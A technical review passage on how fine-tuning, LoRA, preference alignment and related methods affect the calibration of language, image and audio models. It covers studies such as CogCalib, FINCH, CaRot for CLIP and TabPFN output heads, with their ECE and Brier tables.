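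Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $L_{\text{cal}}$ is a penalty on high confidence, such as label smoothing, with strength $\alpha$. The switch $I$ is 1 for examples the model already knows and 0 for the rest. Asking the model every question several times during training would be too slow, so the method counts an example as known if its NLL is below a threshold. The threshold is the value that best separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong in a separate set, and the method updates it during training. An example can therefore start as unknown and become known, at which point the penalty begins to apply. This shortcut agreed with sorting by repeated questioning about 99% of the time on multiple-choice tasks and about 84% of the time on two open-ended tasks.

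CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% relative to standard fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice tasks alone, the reduction was 65%, and ECE was also 56% lower than after temperature scaling. The researchers used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the 57% should not be read as a measurement of full fine-tuning. It also compares two fine-tuned models, so although it shows that much of the miscalibration is avoidable, it doesn't show how much standard fine-tuning changed the pretrained model's calibration.

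### A case where fine-tuning repaired calibration

If data the model already knows cause overconfidence, a task about which it knows almost nothing should be the best case for fine-tuning. Schwager and colleagues tested one such task, in which a model predicted whether a given user would like or dislike a reader comment on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The model saw between 3 and 72 of that user's earlier reactions but neither the news article nor any other context. About three quarters of the comments were in Luxembourgish.

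They fine-tuned two versions of Ministral 3, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 57,185 cases from 3,247 users. The test set had 13,759 cases from 783 other users. The baseline was the share of likes among each user's earlier reactions.

| | Baseline | 3B, before | 3B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.0% | 49.1% | 70.9% | 53.6% | 75.8% |
| Average confidence | 64.8% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 75.3% |
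| ECE | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.009 | 0.200 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.248 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.294 | 0.162 |

Fine-tuning improved the 8B model's calibration by raising its accuracy to match the confidence it already had. Its accuracy rose by 22 points, while its average confidence rose by less than 2. Before fine-tuning, the model was about 74% confident in answers that were little better than guesses, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% confidence would give. The average confidences are calculated from the accuracy and the separate confidences for right and wrong answers that Schwager and colleagues report.

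Fine-tuning also made the model's confidence more informative. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model was 75% confident when right and 72% when wrong, compared with 78% and 66% afterwards. A longer history of reactions had previously made the model more accurate but less confident, but after fine-tuning a longer history increased both accuracy and confidence.

An ECE of 0.006 is about as low as could be measured with this test. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model with similar confidences would score about the same by chance on a test set of this size.

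The conditions favoured good calibration. The training set was large, the model went through it only once, and the labels were noisy, since the same person may react differently to similar comments. This makes it hard for a model to fit its training labels perfectly and then keep enlarging its logits. The pretrained model was also so badly calibrated that almost any competent training would have helped. The test users came from the same site as the training users, so the experiment did not test calibration on shifted data.

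Schwager and colleagues do not say whether they trained all the parameters, but they probably did. They used a memory-saving version of the AdamW algorithm and otherwise kept the default settings of TRL, a training library that updates every parameter unless the user specifies otherwise.

### Scores that rank answers

When the output is a translation or a worked solution, researchers often test whether confidence ranks better outputs above worse ones, rather than testing calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* runs this test on 216 combinations of 12 confidence scores, 3 tasks and 6 models. The tasks are translation from English into Afrikaans, questions about a passage (SQuAD), and school mathematics (GSM8K). The models range from BART to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The scores include token probabilities, comparisons of beam-search candidates, and agreement between outputs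 generated with dropout.

The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how quickly the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are discarded. A PRR of 1 means the confidence score orders the outputs perfectly by quality, and 0 means it does no better than random. Like ROC AUC, PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so it measures something close to refinement and cannot show overconfidence.

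PRR got worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, but this nearly even split mixes scores that point in opposite directions. Average token probability is high when the model is confident, while average token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is high when it is uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, paired scores of this kind have mirrored PRR values, so a fall in PRR for entropy should mean a better ranking.

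Between the first epoch and the end of training, PRR for token probability rose in 15 of the 18 pairs of model and task, while PRR for token entropy fell in 14 of the 18. Without correcting the sign of entropy, this gives 19 improvements and 17 declines. With the correction, there are 29 improvements and 7 declines. The near-even split across all 216 combinations is therefore probably largely an artefact, and on these two scores fine-tuning usually improved the ranking. Most of the declines were on SQuAD, where Llama 3.1-8B had by far the largest.

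Many of the changes are also small compared with the variation between runs. An earlier version of the study, which used four models and a rank correlation instead of PRR, found 96 improvements and 48 declines. Only eight of the improvements and two of the declines were statistically significant.

The researchers also tracked individual test outputs between the first epoch and the last. They call an output relatively overconfident if its confidence rose while its quality fell, and relatively underconfident if the reverse happened. With average log probability as the score, 51% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers on SQuAD became relatively overconfident and 12% relatively underconfident. On translation, 80% of Flan-T5's outputs became relatively underconfident. BART's confidence on SQuAD and GSM8K was also slightly higher for inputs that resembled the training data, which is a reason for confidence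 to rise without any gain in quality.

Scores based on agreement between outputs seemed to drift towards underconfidence, but this finding may also come from reading the score backwards. The score measures variation between dropout samples, so it is high when the model is unsure. If the researchers treated it as confidence without reversing it, an output that became better and more consistent would count as underconfident.

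Training set size had a modest effect. The main runs used 7,000 to 10,000 examples, and a separate experiment used 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. With a fixed number of epochs, the ranking differed significantly between sizes in 13 of 144 combinations, but larger training sets also meant more steps. With training fixed at 2,500 steps, only 5 combinations differed. One extra epoch could lower PRR by as much as 0.29, so when training stops may matter more than the number of labels. Neither experiment shows whether having few labels causes overconfidence, because PRR doesn't measure it.

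A smaller test measured how well the scores picked out correct answers to TruthfulQA questions. Average token probability was better at this after fine-tuning for BART, Flan-T5 and Gemma 2-2B. For Llama 3.1-8B, the chance that a correct answer scored above a wrong one fell from 0.53 to 0.47, which is no better than random scoring.

The study doesn't specify whether it trained all parameters. All fine-tuning ran on a single RTX 8000 graphics card, which has 48 GB of memory. At the usual 16-bit precision, the weights and gradients of a 14-billion-parameter model alone would need about 56 GB. The study therefore probably trained only some of the parameters in its largest models, while BART and Flan-T5 were small enough for full updates.

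### Confidence that the model states

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* compares the confidence a model writes out before and after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-following model Qwen3-4B on three tasks it did badly: facts about 200 invented authors, university-level chemistry, and following instructions in Galician. Then they tested its stated confidence on TruthfulQA. None of the three tasks trains a model to state its confidence, so the test shows a side effect of fine-tuning.

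Their own method, FINCH, rests on a bound on how much one training step can damage old abilities. When the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the rise in loss on old tasks is at most about

$$C\,\eta\,\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}},$$

where $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the loss on the current batch of training examples and $C$ is a constant. Batches with a high loss have larger gradients, which change the model more. FINCH therefore sets the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}}$, up to a cap, so a batch with a loss of 4 gets half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

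The other methods in the comparison also limit forgetting. FLOW gives less weight to training sequences with a high loss, while DFT, TALR and STM reduce or remove the influence of individual tokens to which the model assigns low probability. L2 regularisation here pulls the weights towards their pretrained values, and WiSE-FT averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. The comparison lists LoRA separately from standard fine-tuning, which implies that the standard version updates every parameter.

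| Method | Accuracy on invented authors | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score: authors | Chemistry | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| FLOW | 77.5% | −11.7 | +12.8 | −1.1 | +6.2 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −4.9 | +6.7 | +6.5 | +1.6 |
| TALR | 62.5% | −5.4 | +12.7 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| STM | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +12.3 |
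| L2 regularisation | 83.5% | −12.0 | +13.6 | +6.7 | +5.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | −19.9 | +17.5 | +1.2 | +6.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 | +5.2 | +12.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 | +2.6 | +3.3 |

The first three columns of figures are for the task of learning about the invented authors, on which the pretrained model scored 53.5%. Brier changes are in hundredths, and a positive number means a worse score. Standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score on all three tasks, but by very different amounts. LoRA did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning on the invented authors and clearly worse on the other two tasks. STM and DFT did the least harm on the invented authors, but the models trained with them had barely learned the task.

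Much of the harm on the authors task may come from lost knowledge. Across the nine methods, the Brier score worsened most where TruthfulQA accuracy fell most, with a correlation of 0.89. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and its accuracy falls from 70% to 56.1%. Its Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.36, or by 11 points, which would be three quarters of the 14.7 points measured after standard fine-tuning. Such a model is still miscalibrated, since its confidence did not fall with its accuracy. But the cause would not be the growth of confidence that the training curves in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* show.

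The same arithmetic doesn't explain FINCH's result. Its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, which would add about 2 points to the Brier score of a model that always states 90%, but the measured rise was 9.1. Most of the rise must therefore come from a change in the confidence levels the model states, or in how well they match its right and wrong answers. FINCH reduced forgetting on general benchmarks by 93% on average, but on chemistry it harmed stated confidence slightly more than standard fine-tuning did.

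One possible reason is that fine-tuning can damage the ability to state a sensible confidence score. After standard fine-tuning on the invented authors, Qwen3-4B's score on an instruction-following test fell by 9.4 points, and its answers on that test shrank from about 1,700 characters to 570. A model trained to give short factual replies may give a perfunctory number when asked for its confidence. However, FINCH preserved instruction following, so this can't explain the harm to calibration that remained with that method.

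These results come from one small model and have no error bars. The reliability figures for FLOW and standard fine-tuning on Galician are identical in every column, which suggests a copying mistake. The researchers did not measure token probabilities on TruthfulQA, so it is unclear whether FINCH would help there. It might not, because the schedule raises the learning rate as the loss falls, and *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* attributes overconfidence to low-loss examples.

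### Training on human preferences

Most chatbots go through a further stage, preference alignment, that does not train on correct labels. People or other models judge which of two responses is better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely, through reinforcement learning or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on the pairs. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found a version of Llama 3.1-8B significantly overconfident after DPO, and describes pretrained models as typically well calibrated. It attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model comes to favour the preferred response almost exclusively, and does the same with answers to questions that have a right answer. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?* (2024) found that the effect of alignment depends on how researchers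 measure calibration. With a strict calibration metric and confidence taken from the answer choices, alignment harmed calibration in every model and task tested. Neither paper's result measures the effect of fine-tuning on labelled data. Preference alignment usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison between a pretrained model and a finished chatbot combines the effects of both.

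## Do image and audio models lose calibration when fine-tuned?

Full fine-tuning often leaves image and audio models miscalibrated, either overconfident or underconfident. CLIP became much worse calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of images after training on ImageNet, probably because it was overconfident. An audio model fine-tuned on a few hundred recordings of spoken digits was right 98.7% of the time, but its average confidence was about 19%. Several of the most accurate recent image classifiers are also underconfident, though much less so.

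### Fine-tuning on 50 to 10,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the same experiment on images, text and audio, each with its own encoder, a pretrained network that turns an input into a feature vector. They used DINOv2 for photographs of objects, E5 for messages from online discussion groups (the 20 Newsgroups dataset), and CLAP for recordings of spoken digits (AudioMNIST). CLAP is an audio counterpart of CLIP, pretrained on sounds and their descriptions.

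Each task had ten classes, with 5, 20, 50, 100 or 400 labelled examples per class. Audio tasks were also tested with 1,000. The researchers adapted the encoders by linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and averaged results over five random seeds. They trained a new linear output layer on 80% of the labelled examples and used accuracy on the other 20% for early stopping.

With five examples per class, full fine-tuning was less accurate than linear probing on all three tasks, including the discussion messages (30.1% versus 43.5%) and the spoken digits (19.4% versus 21.0%). With 20 examples per class, full fine-tuning was more accurate on the digits, at 89.8% versus 53.9% for linear probing. CLAP was pretrained on general sounds, so its original features separate spoken digits poorly and updating the whole encoder helps a great deal.

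Calibration was poor after fine-tuning, whatever the size of the training set. Averaged over the three tasks and over LoRA and full fine-tuning, ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.23 across small, medium and large training sets. The audio task accounts for much of these averages. The medium group, with 50 or 100 examples per class, covers 12 combinations of task, method and size. With 50 examples per class, AudioMNIST had ECEs of 0.795 for full fine-tuning and 0.376 for LoRA. These two results contribute about 0.098 to the group's average, or at least two fifths of it.

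### Why a model with 98.7% accuracy had an ECE of 0.79

The model's ECE of 0.79 shows that it was underconfident, because an overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which was 1.3% here. The reliability diagrams from Zhang and colleagues confirm this, with no prediction above 0.25 confidence. The accuracy and ECE together imply an average confidence of about 0.19, whereas guessing evenly among ten digits would give 0.10.

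The logits were too small. CLAP scales every feature vector to length 1, so the logits can grow only if the output layer's weights grow. In full fine-tuning, the output layer had a small learning rate and its weights grew slowly, while the encoder quickly learned to separate the digits. Validation accuracy levelled off, and early stopping ended the training before confidence had risen to match accuracy.

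If the nine wrong digits have equal logits, a confidence of 0.19 means that the top logit is about 0.76 above the rest. A confidence of 0.987 requires a lead of about 6.5, more than eight times as large. Validation loss could have revealed this gap, which validation accuracy could not. At a confidence of 0.19 in the right answer, the loss is about 1.7, not far below the 2.3 of a uniform guess, so a stopping rule based on the loss would probably have let training continue.

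This may also explain why the ECE peaked at a medium training set size. With five examples per class, the model was rarely right, so low confidence was roughly appropriate. With many examples, each epoch contains more updates, so the weights have more time to grow.

### Replacing the output layer with TabPFN

Zhang and colleagues then threw away the trained output layer and kept the fine-tuned encoder. They compressed each of its feature vectors to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This gave a table with one row per labelled example, which TabPFN used as its context.

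| Labelled examples per class | Accuracy, own output layer | Accuracy, TabPFN on fine-tuned encoder | Accuracy, TabPFN on frozen encoder | ECE, TabPFN on fine-tuned encoder | ECE, TabPFN on frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 20 | 67% | 74% | 71% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 50 or 100 | 91% | 91% | 88% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 400 or 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned results in the table average LoRA and full fine-tuning. TabPFN's ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.13 to 0.23 for the trained output layers. Accuracy rose or stayed the same in 29 of the 32 combinations of task, method and size. The gain averaged 14.1 points where the trained output layer's accuracy had been below 70%, and 0.4 points where it had been above 90%.

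On the spoken digits, the miscalibration clearly came from the output layer. With at least 20 examples per class, TabPFN had an ECE of 0.001 to 0.020 on the fine-tuned features and 0.046 to 0.104 on the frozen ones, so fine-tuning had made the features better for estimating probabilities. Temperature scaling also points to the output layer, since it cut the fully fine-tuned model's ECE from 0.795 to 0.016 with 50 examples per class.

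The results in the discussion messages were the opposite, with TabPFN's ECE higher on fine-tuned features (0.06 to 0.11) than on frozen ones (0.03 to 0.06). The fine-tuned encoder was still better calibrated with TabPFN than with its own output layer, but part of the calibration loss came from the features.

One possible but untested reason is that TabPFN assumes the labelled rows and the test rows come from the same source. An encoder that has learned the labels of its training messages places them in tight, well-separated clusters, while new messages overlap more. The labelled rows then make the task look easier than it is, and TabPFN becomes too confident. The problem would be smaller for the spoken digits, because almost every new recording falls into the right cluster.

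The comparison also slightly favoured TabPFN, because its context included all the labelled examples, while the output layer learned from only 80% of them. When both used the same 80% and a temperature fitted on the rest, their ECEs were about the same. TabPFN still had slightly lower NLL, at 0.134 versus 0.146 on images and 0.103 versus 0.116 on audio. Temperature scaling could therefore have provided most of TabPFN's benefit in the main experiment. TabPFN's practical advantage is that it needs no held-out data for this correction.

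TabPFN was also well calibrated when Zhang and colleagues tested it on frozen features from 11 encoders across 14 datasets. With ten classes and 100 examples per class, its average ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.069 for logistic regression, which amounts to a linear probe. TabDPT and the second version of TabICL did better still, both with an ECE of 0.019. Tanna and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning harmed the calibration of TabDPT and an earlier TabICL, so these model families seem to be well calibrated as long as their own parameters stay fixed. Logistic regression was better calibrated than TabPFN on some datasets, such as AudioMNIST, where its ECE was 0.020 against TabPFN's 0.058.

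A drawback of TabPFN's probabilities is that they produce long lists of candidate answers. A standard method adds classes to the list, most probable first, until the list should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Because TabPFN spreads a little probability over many classes, its lists averaged 5.1 to 6.2 of the ten classes, compared with 3.8 to 6.0 for the fine-tuned output layers. On frozen encoders, a randomised version of the method, which sometimes leaves out the last class, shortened TabPFN's lists from 5.5 classes to 1.4.

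All of these test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and the experiment fine-tuned only one encoder on one dataset for each type of data. It therefore shows what can go wrong with few labels but is weak evidence about how often it does.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Unlike most image encoders, CLIP can give class probabilities before any fine-tuning. It compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities. Oh and colleagues could therefore test the same model on the same task before and after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. They also tested it on five shifted datasets, which show ImageNet classes in other kinds of pictures.

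| | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 81.5% | 0.057 | 0.088 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 61.9% | 71.7% | 0.055 | 0.147 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 77.7% | 70.1% | 0.054 | 0.116 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 50.0% | 44.0% | 0.097 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.085 | 0.254 |
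| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 54.2% | 52.6% | 0.078 | 0.275 |

These figures are for ViT-B/16, the mid-sized version of CLIP. On ImageNet itself, accuracy rose by 13 points but calibration worsened, as is common, with ECE rising by 0.03. Calibration worsened much more on the shifted datasets, where average ECE rose from 0.074 to 0.219.

ECE nearly tripled on both ImageNet-V2 and the sketches, even though accuracy rose by almost ten points on the first and about one point on the second, so lost accuracy cannot explain the increase. A shortage of labels cannot explain it either, because ImageNet has more than a million training images. Two other versions of CLIP behaved the same way. Their average ECE under shift rose from 0.096 to 0.280 for a convolutional network and from 0.071 to 0.204 for the larger transformer.

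The error is probably overconfidence, because a training method that restrains confidence removed most of the increase. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) also found that overconfidence was the more severe problem, although some of its examples are underconfident. It measures how far the model's logits move from those of the original CLIP during fine-tuning. On the classes used for training, accuracy levelled off while the logits kept moving. On classes absent from training, ECE reached its lowest value early, then rose as the logits moved further from the originals, while accuracy changed only gradually. Overconfidence can occur even when very few parameters are updated, since *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) also sets out to reduce it in adapted CLIP models.

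### Can CLIP keep its calibration during fine-tuning?

Oh and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with four ways of training CLIP that aim to keep it accurate on shifted data. LP-FT does linear probing before fine-tuning. FLYP keeps the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption, and makes the captions from class names. Lipsum-FT adds a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. CaRot, their own method, combines a contrastive loss with two other terms.

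| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 0.057 | 58.4% | 0.074 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 0.088 | 57.5% | 0.219 |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 0.064 | 59.4% | 0.184 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 0.051 | 59.9% | 0.147 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 0.038 | 61.0% | 0.091 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 0.047 | 62.6% | 0.079 |

CaRot made CLIP almost 15 points more accurate on ImageNet, lowered its ECE there and left its ECE under shift almost unchanged. CaRot updates both the image encoder and the text encoder, so changing a model's parameters does not in itself destroy calibration. ECE under shift also changed little for the larger transformer, from 0.071 zero-shot to 0.074 after CaRot. For the convolutional network, however, it rose from 0.096 to 0.171 even with CaRot.

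The term that matters most in CaRot is self-distillation. Alongside the model in training, the method keeps a slow-moving copy, called the teacher. After each step it updates the teacher's parameters $\psi$ from the current parameters $\theta$:

$$\psi \leftarrow \alpha\,\psi + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$

With $\alpha$ near 1, the teacher changes slowly and stays closer to the original CLIP. A penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's, which discourages sudden jumps in confidence. Xie and colleagues used a similar method, with an early copy of a language model as the anchor.

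The other term pushes the columns of the image encoder's last weight matrix to be perpendicular to one another, so that the features vary in many directions. Oh and colleagues justify it with a bound on the squared calibration error under shift, which in simplified form is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{familiar}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

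Here $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and $\Delta$ is the best single model's error on both kinds of data. The bound suggests that calibration on familiar data and varied features should both help when the data shifts.

However, the bound guarantees nothing. The derivation scales every feature to a variance of 1, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is at most 1 and the term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. The squared gap between two probabilities is never more than 1 anyway.

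The argument rests on the experiments, which favour self-distillation. Adding it to the contrastive loss cut ECE under shift from 0.184 to 0.077. Adding the perpendicularity term as well left ECE under shift almost unchanged, at 0.079, and lowered ECE on ImageNet slightly, from 0.052 to 0.047. The best distillation weight can differ between ImageNet and shifted images. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, ECE under shift fell throughout, whereas ECE on ImageNet fell from 0.065 to 0.039 at a weight of 1, then rose to 0.063 at 2.

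### Recent image models that are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six image classifiers on ImageNet. Three recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of roughly 77% if it was underconfident throughout. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

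All three underconfident models were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. The Vision Transformer was too, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and heavy regularisation as possible causes but did not separate their effects. Regularisation is plausible because modern training recipes often include methods like mixup, which limit confidence.

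Unfamiliar data usually lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence, so calibration gets worse in an overconfident model and may improve in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones. On artificially corrupted images, the recent models' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe.

For the same reason, correcting an underconfident model on familiar data can worsen its calibration on shifted data. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 86% and a confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these to 72% and 70%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two. If temperature scaling had first raised the confidence to 86%, and the shift then lowered it by the same seven points, the model would be 79% confident and 72% accurate, a gap of seven points. Temperature scaling had this effect on EVA, raising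 its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of corruption.

### Fine-tuned models against models trained from scratch

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks for *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Some models started from random parameters and others from pretrained encoders, including DINOv2, CLIP and, for the medical tasks, BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. The dataset shifts were realistic, such as a different scanner, hospital or country.

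On both familiar and shifted data, the fine-tuned models were clearly better calibrated than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. The advantage came from pretraining rather than model size. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a Vision Transformer trained from scratch was worse calibrated than one of the same size fine-tuned from DINOv2. The study does not separate full from partial fine-tuning or measure any model before fine-tuning, so it supports starting from a pretrained model but does not show that fine-tuning preserves that model's calibration.

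Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to make corrections hold up better under shift. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten ordinary images, and labelled each texture with an equal probability for every class. This pushes confidence down because the fitted temperature must also suit images on which the model should be unsure. For fine-tuned models, the method gave the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. However, it often raised ECE on familiar data, the same trade-off that strong self-distillation produced in CLIP.

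Without a correction after training, combining label smoothing with a penalty on confident predictions worked best under shift on six of the eight tasks for fine-tuned models. With a correction, the choice of training loss made little consistent difference.

Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further, and three fine-tuned models did best. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model before averaging was the most robust method under distribution shift. Adding the textures often made the averaged predictions worse.

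### Medical and satellite images

Medical images are a harder test than ImageNet because they look different from most pretraining data and labeled examples are often scarce. Hekler and colleagues took four models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. They trained a new output layer first and then the whole network, with smaller learning rates for the early layers. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks.

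When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, underconfidence no longer protected the models as it had on ImageNet. ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from how these models had learned ImageNet, particularly from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from their architecture. A team that picks a model for its calibration on ImageNet should therefore measure its calibration again after fine-tuning.

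Neither medical comparison includes calibration before fine-tuning, which was impossible to measure for the ImageNet models. BioMedCLIP could give class probabilities zero-shot, as CLIP does, so measuring its calibration before and after full fine-tuning would directly test the effect of fine-tuning on medical images.

For satellite images, the evidence covers only frozen encoders. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 of them and added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to the test images. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, clean-data ECE was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and 0.024 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under moderately heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Severe overconfidence under shift can therefore occur even when the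 encoder is not fine-tuned.

The satellite encoders' features tended to change less when the images degraded, and encoders with more rigid features tended to become more overconfident. If the features barely change when a cloud covers the scene, the output layer has little basis for lowering its confidence. This link is only a correlation across encoders, and Panopticon was the least overconfident despite its rigid features. It still complicates the idea that preserving pretrained features protects calibration, because stable features help only if they reflect that an image has become hard to read.

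When Lehmann and colleagues cut the training data from 75% to 1%, the encoders' ranking by accuracy changed moderately (rank correlation 0.75), but their ranking by calibration changed much more (0.28). They did not fine-tune the encoders, and they leave open whether fine-tuning would change these results. They cite a benchmark in which the choice of fine-tuning strategy made little difference to accuracy on shifted satellite data, but that benchmark did not measure calibration.

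## Does updating fewer parameters protect calibration?

Updating fewer parameters does not reliably protect calibration. LoRA is sometimes better calibrated than full fine-tuning and sometimes worse, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Prompt tuning changes only a few thousand parameters at the input of CLIP's text encoder, yet it can leave CLIP underconfident on some classes and overconfident on others. Averaging over many plausible versions of the LoRA weights improves calibration, but temperature scaling achieves much of the same gain with almost no extra computation.

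### What LoRA, adapters and prompt tuning change

LoRA adds a trainable low-rank product, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters instead of $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$. At rank 8, that is 0.4% as many for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in Llama-2-7B.

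The low rank also limits how the update can change the layer's output. For an input $x$, LoRA adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$ to the output. The matrix $A$ compresses $x$ into $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those into a change in the output. At rank 8, that change depends on only eight directions in the input and is always a combination of eight fixed directions in the output.

The original adapter modules compress each hidden vector, apply a nonlinear function and expand the result. Other methods train even fewer parameters. (IA)³ trains vectors that multiply hidden values entry by entry. VeRA freezes two random low-rank matrices, shares them across all layers and trains only the vectors that scale them. Prompt tuning freezes the network and adds trainable vectors to its input.

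### Why a small update might help, and why it might not

A method with few trainable parameters may be unable to fit all the training labels, and the remaining errors would limit logit growth. Small updates may also preserve more of the pretrained features. Either effect should leave the model less overconfident than full fine-tuning would, especially when labels are few.

But the rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, not the size of the change. Suppose the last layer computes the hidden vector $h = W_0 x$, and the output layer computes a two-class margin $m = w^\top h$. Consider the rank-1 update

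$$\Delta W = 2\,\frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,W_0.$$

The new margin is $w^\top (W_0 + \Delta W)x = m + 2m = 3m$. This rank-one update triples every margin without changing any answer, so a low rank does not prevent logit growth. In classification, LoRA users also normally train a new output layer in full, which can enlarge the logits by itself.

A model can fit a small training set by updating few parameters. When Xie and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices, Llama3-8B still became overconfident, with average confidence near 100% despite its errors.

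### Direct comparisons with full fine-tuning

*HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for RoBERTa-large on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The study is small and computed ECE with ten bins.

| Task | Training examples | ECE, full fine-tuning | ECE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.120 ± 0.025 |
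| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.035 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.001 |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 105,000 | 0.072 ± 0.002 | 0.036 ± 0.011 |
| MRPC (do the sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 0.111 ± 0.023 | 0.088 ± 0.012 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from the other?) | 2,500 | 0.104 ± 0.045 | 0.124 ± 0.007 |

LoRA also had the lower ECE on the sixth task, MNLI. Of the five differences in the table, only the one on QNLI is clearly larger than the spread between runs. On QNLI, LoRA was also slightly more accurate (93.1% against 92.6%) and had a lower Brier score (0.114 against 0.145). The results do not show a larger benefit when labels are scarce, since LoRA did worse on RTE, the task with the fewest labels. But that comparison is weak because the fully fine-tuned RTE model started from weights already trained on MNLI, a very similar task.

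A model can be calibrated overall but overconfident for one group of people and underconfident for another. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, therefore compared LoRA and full fine-tuning across groups defined by attributes such as religion and race. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, to detect hate speech, and two image models to classify faces. ECE was low and similar for both methods, and neither was consistently better. This held even for the religious groups on which Llama-2's ECE was highest.

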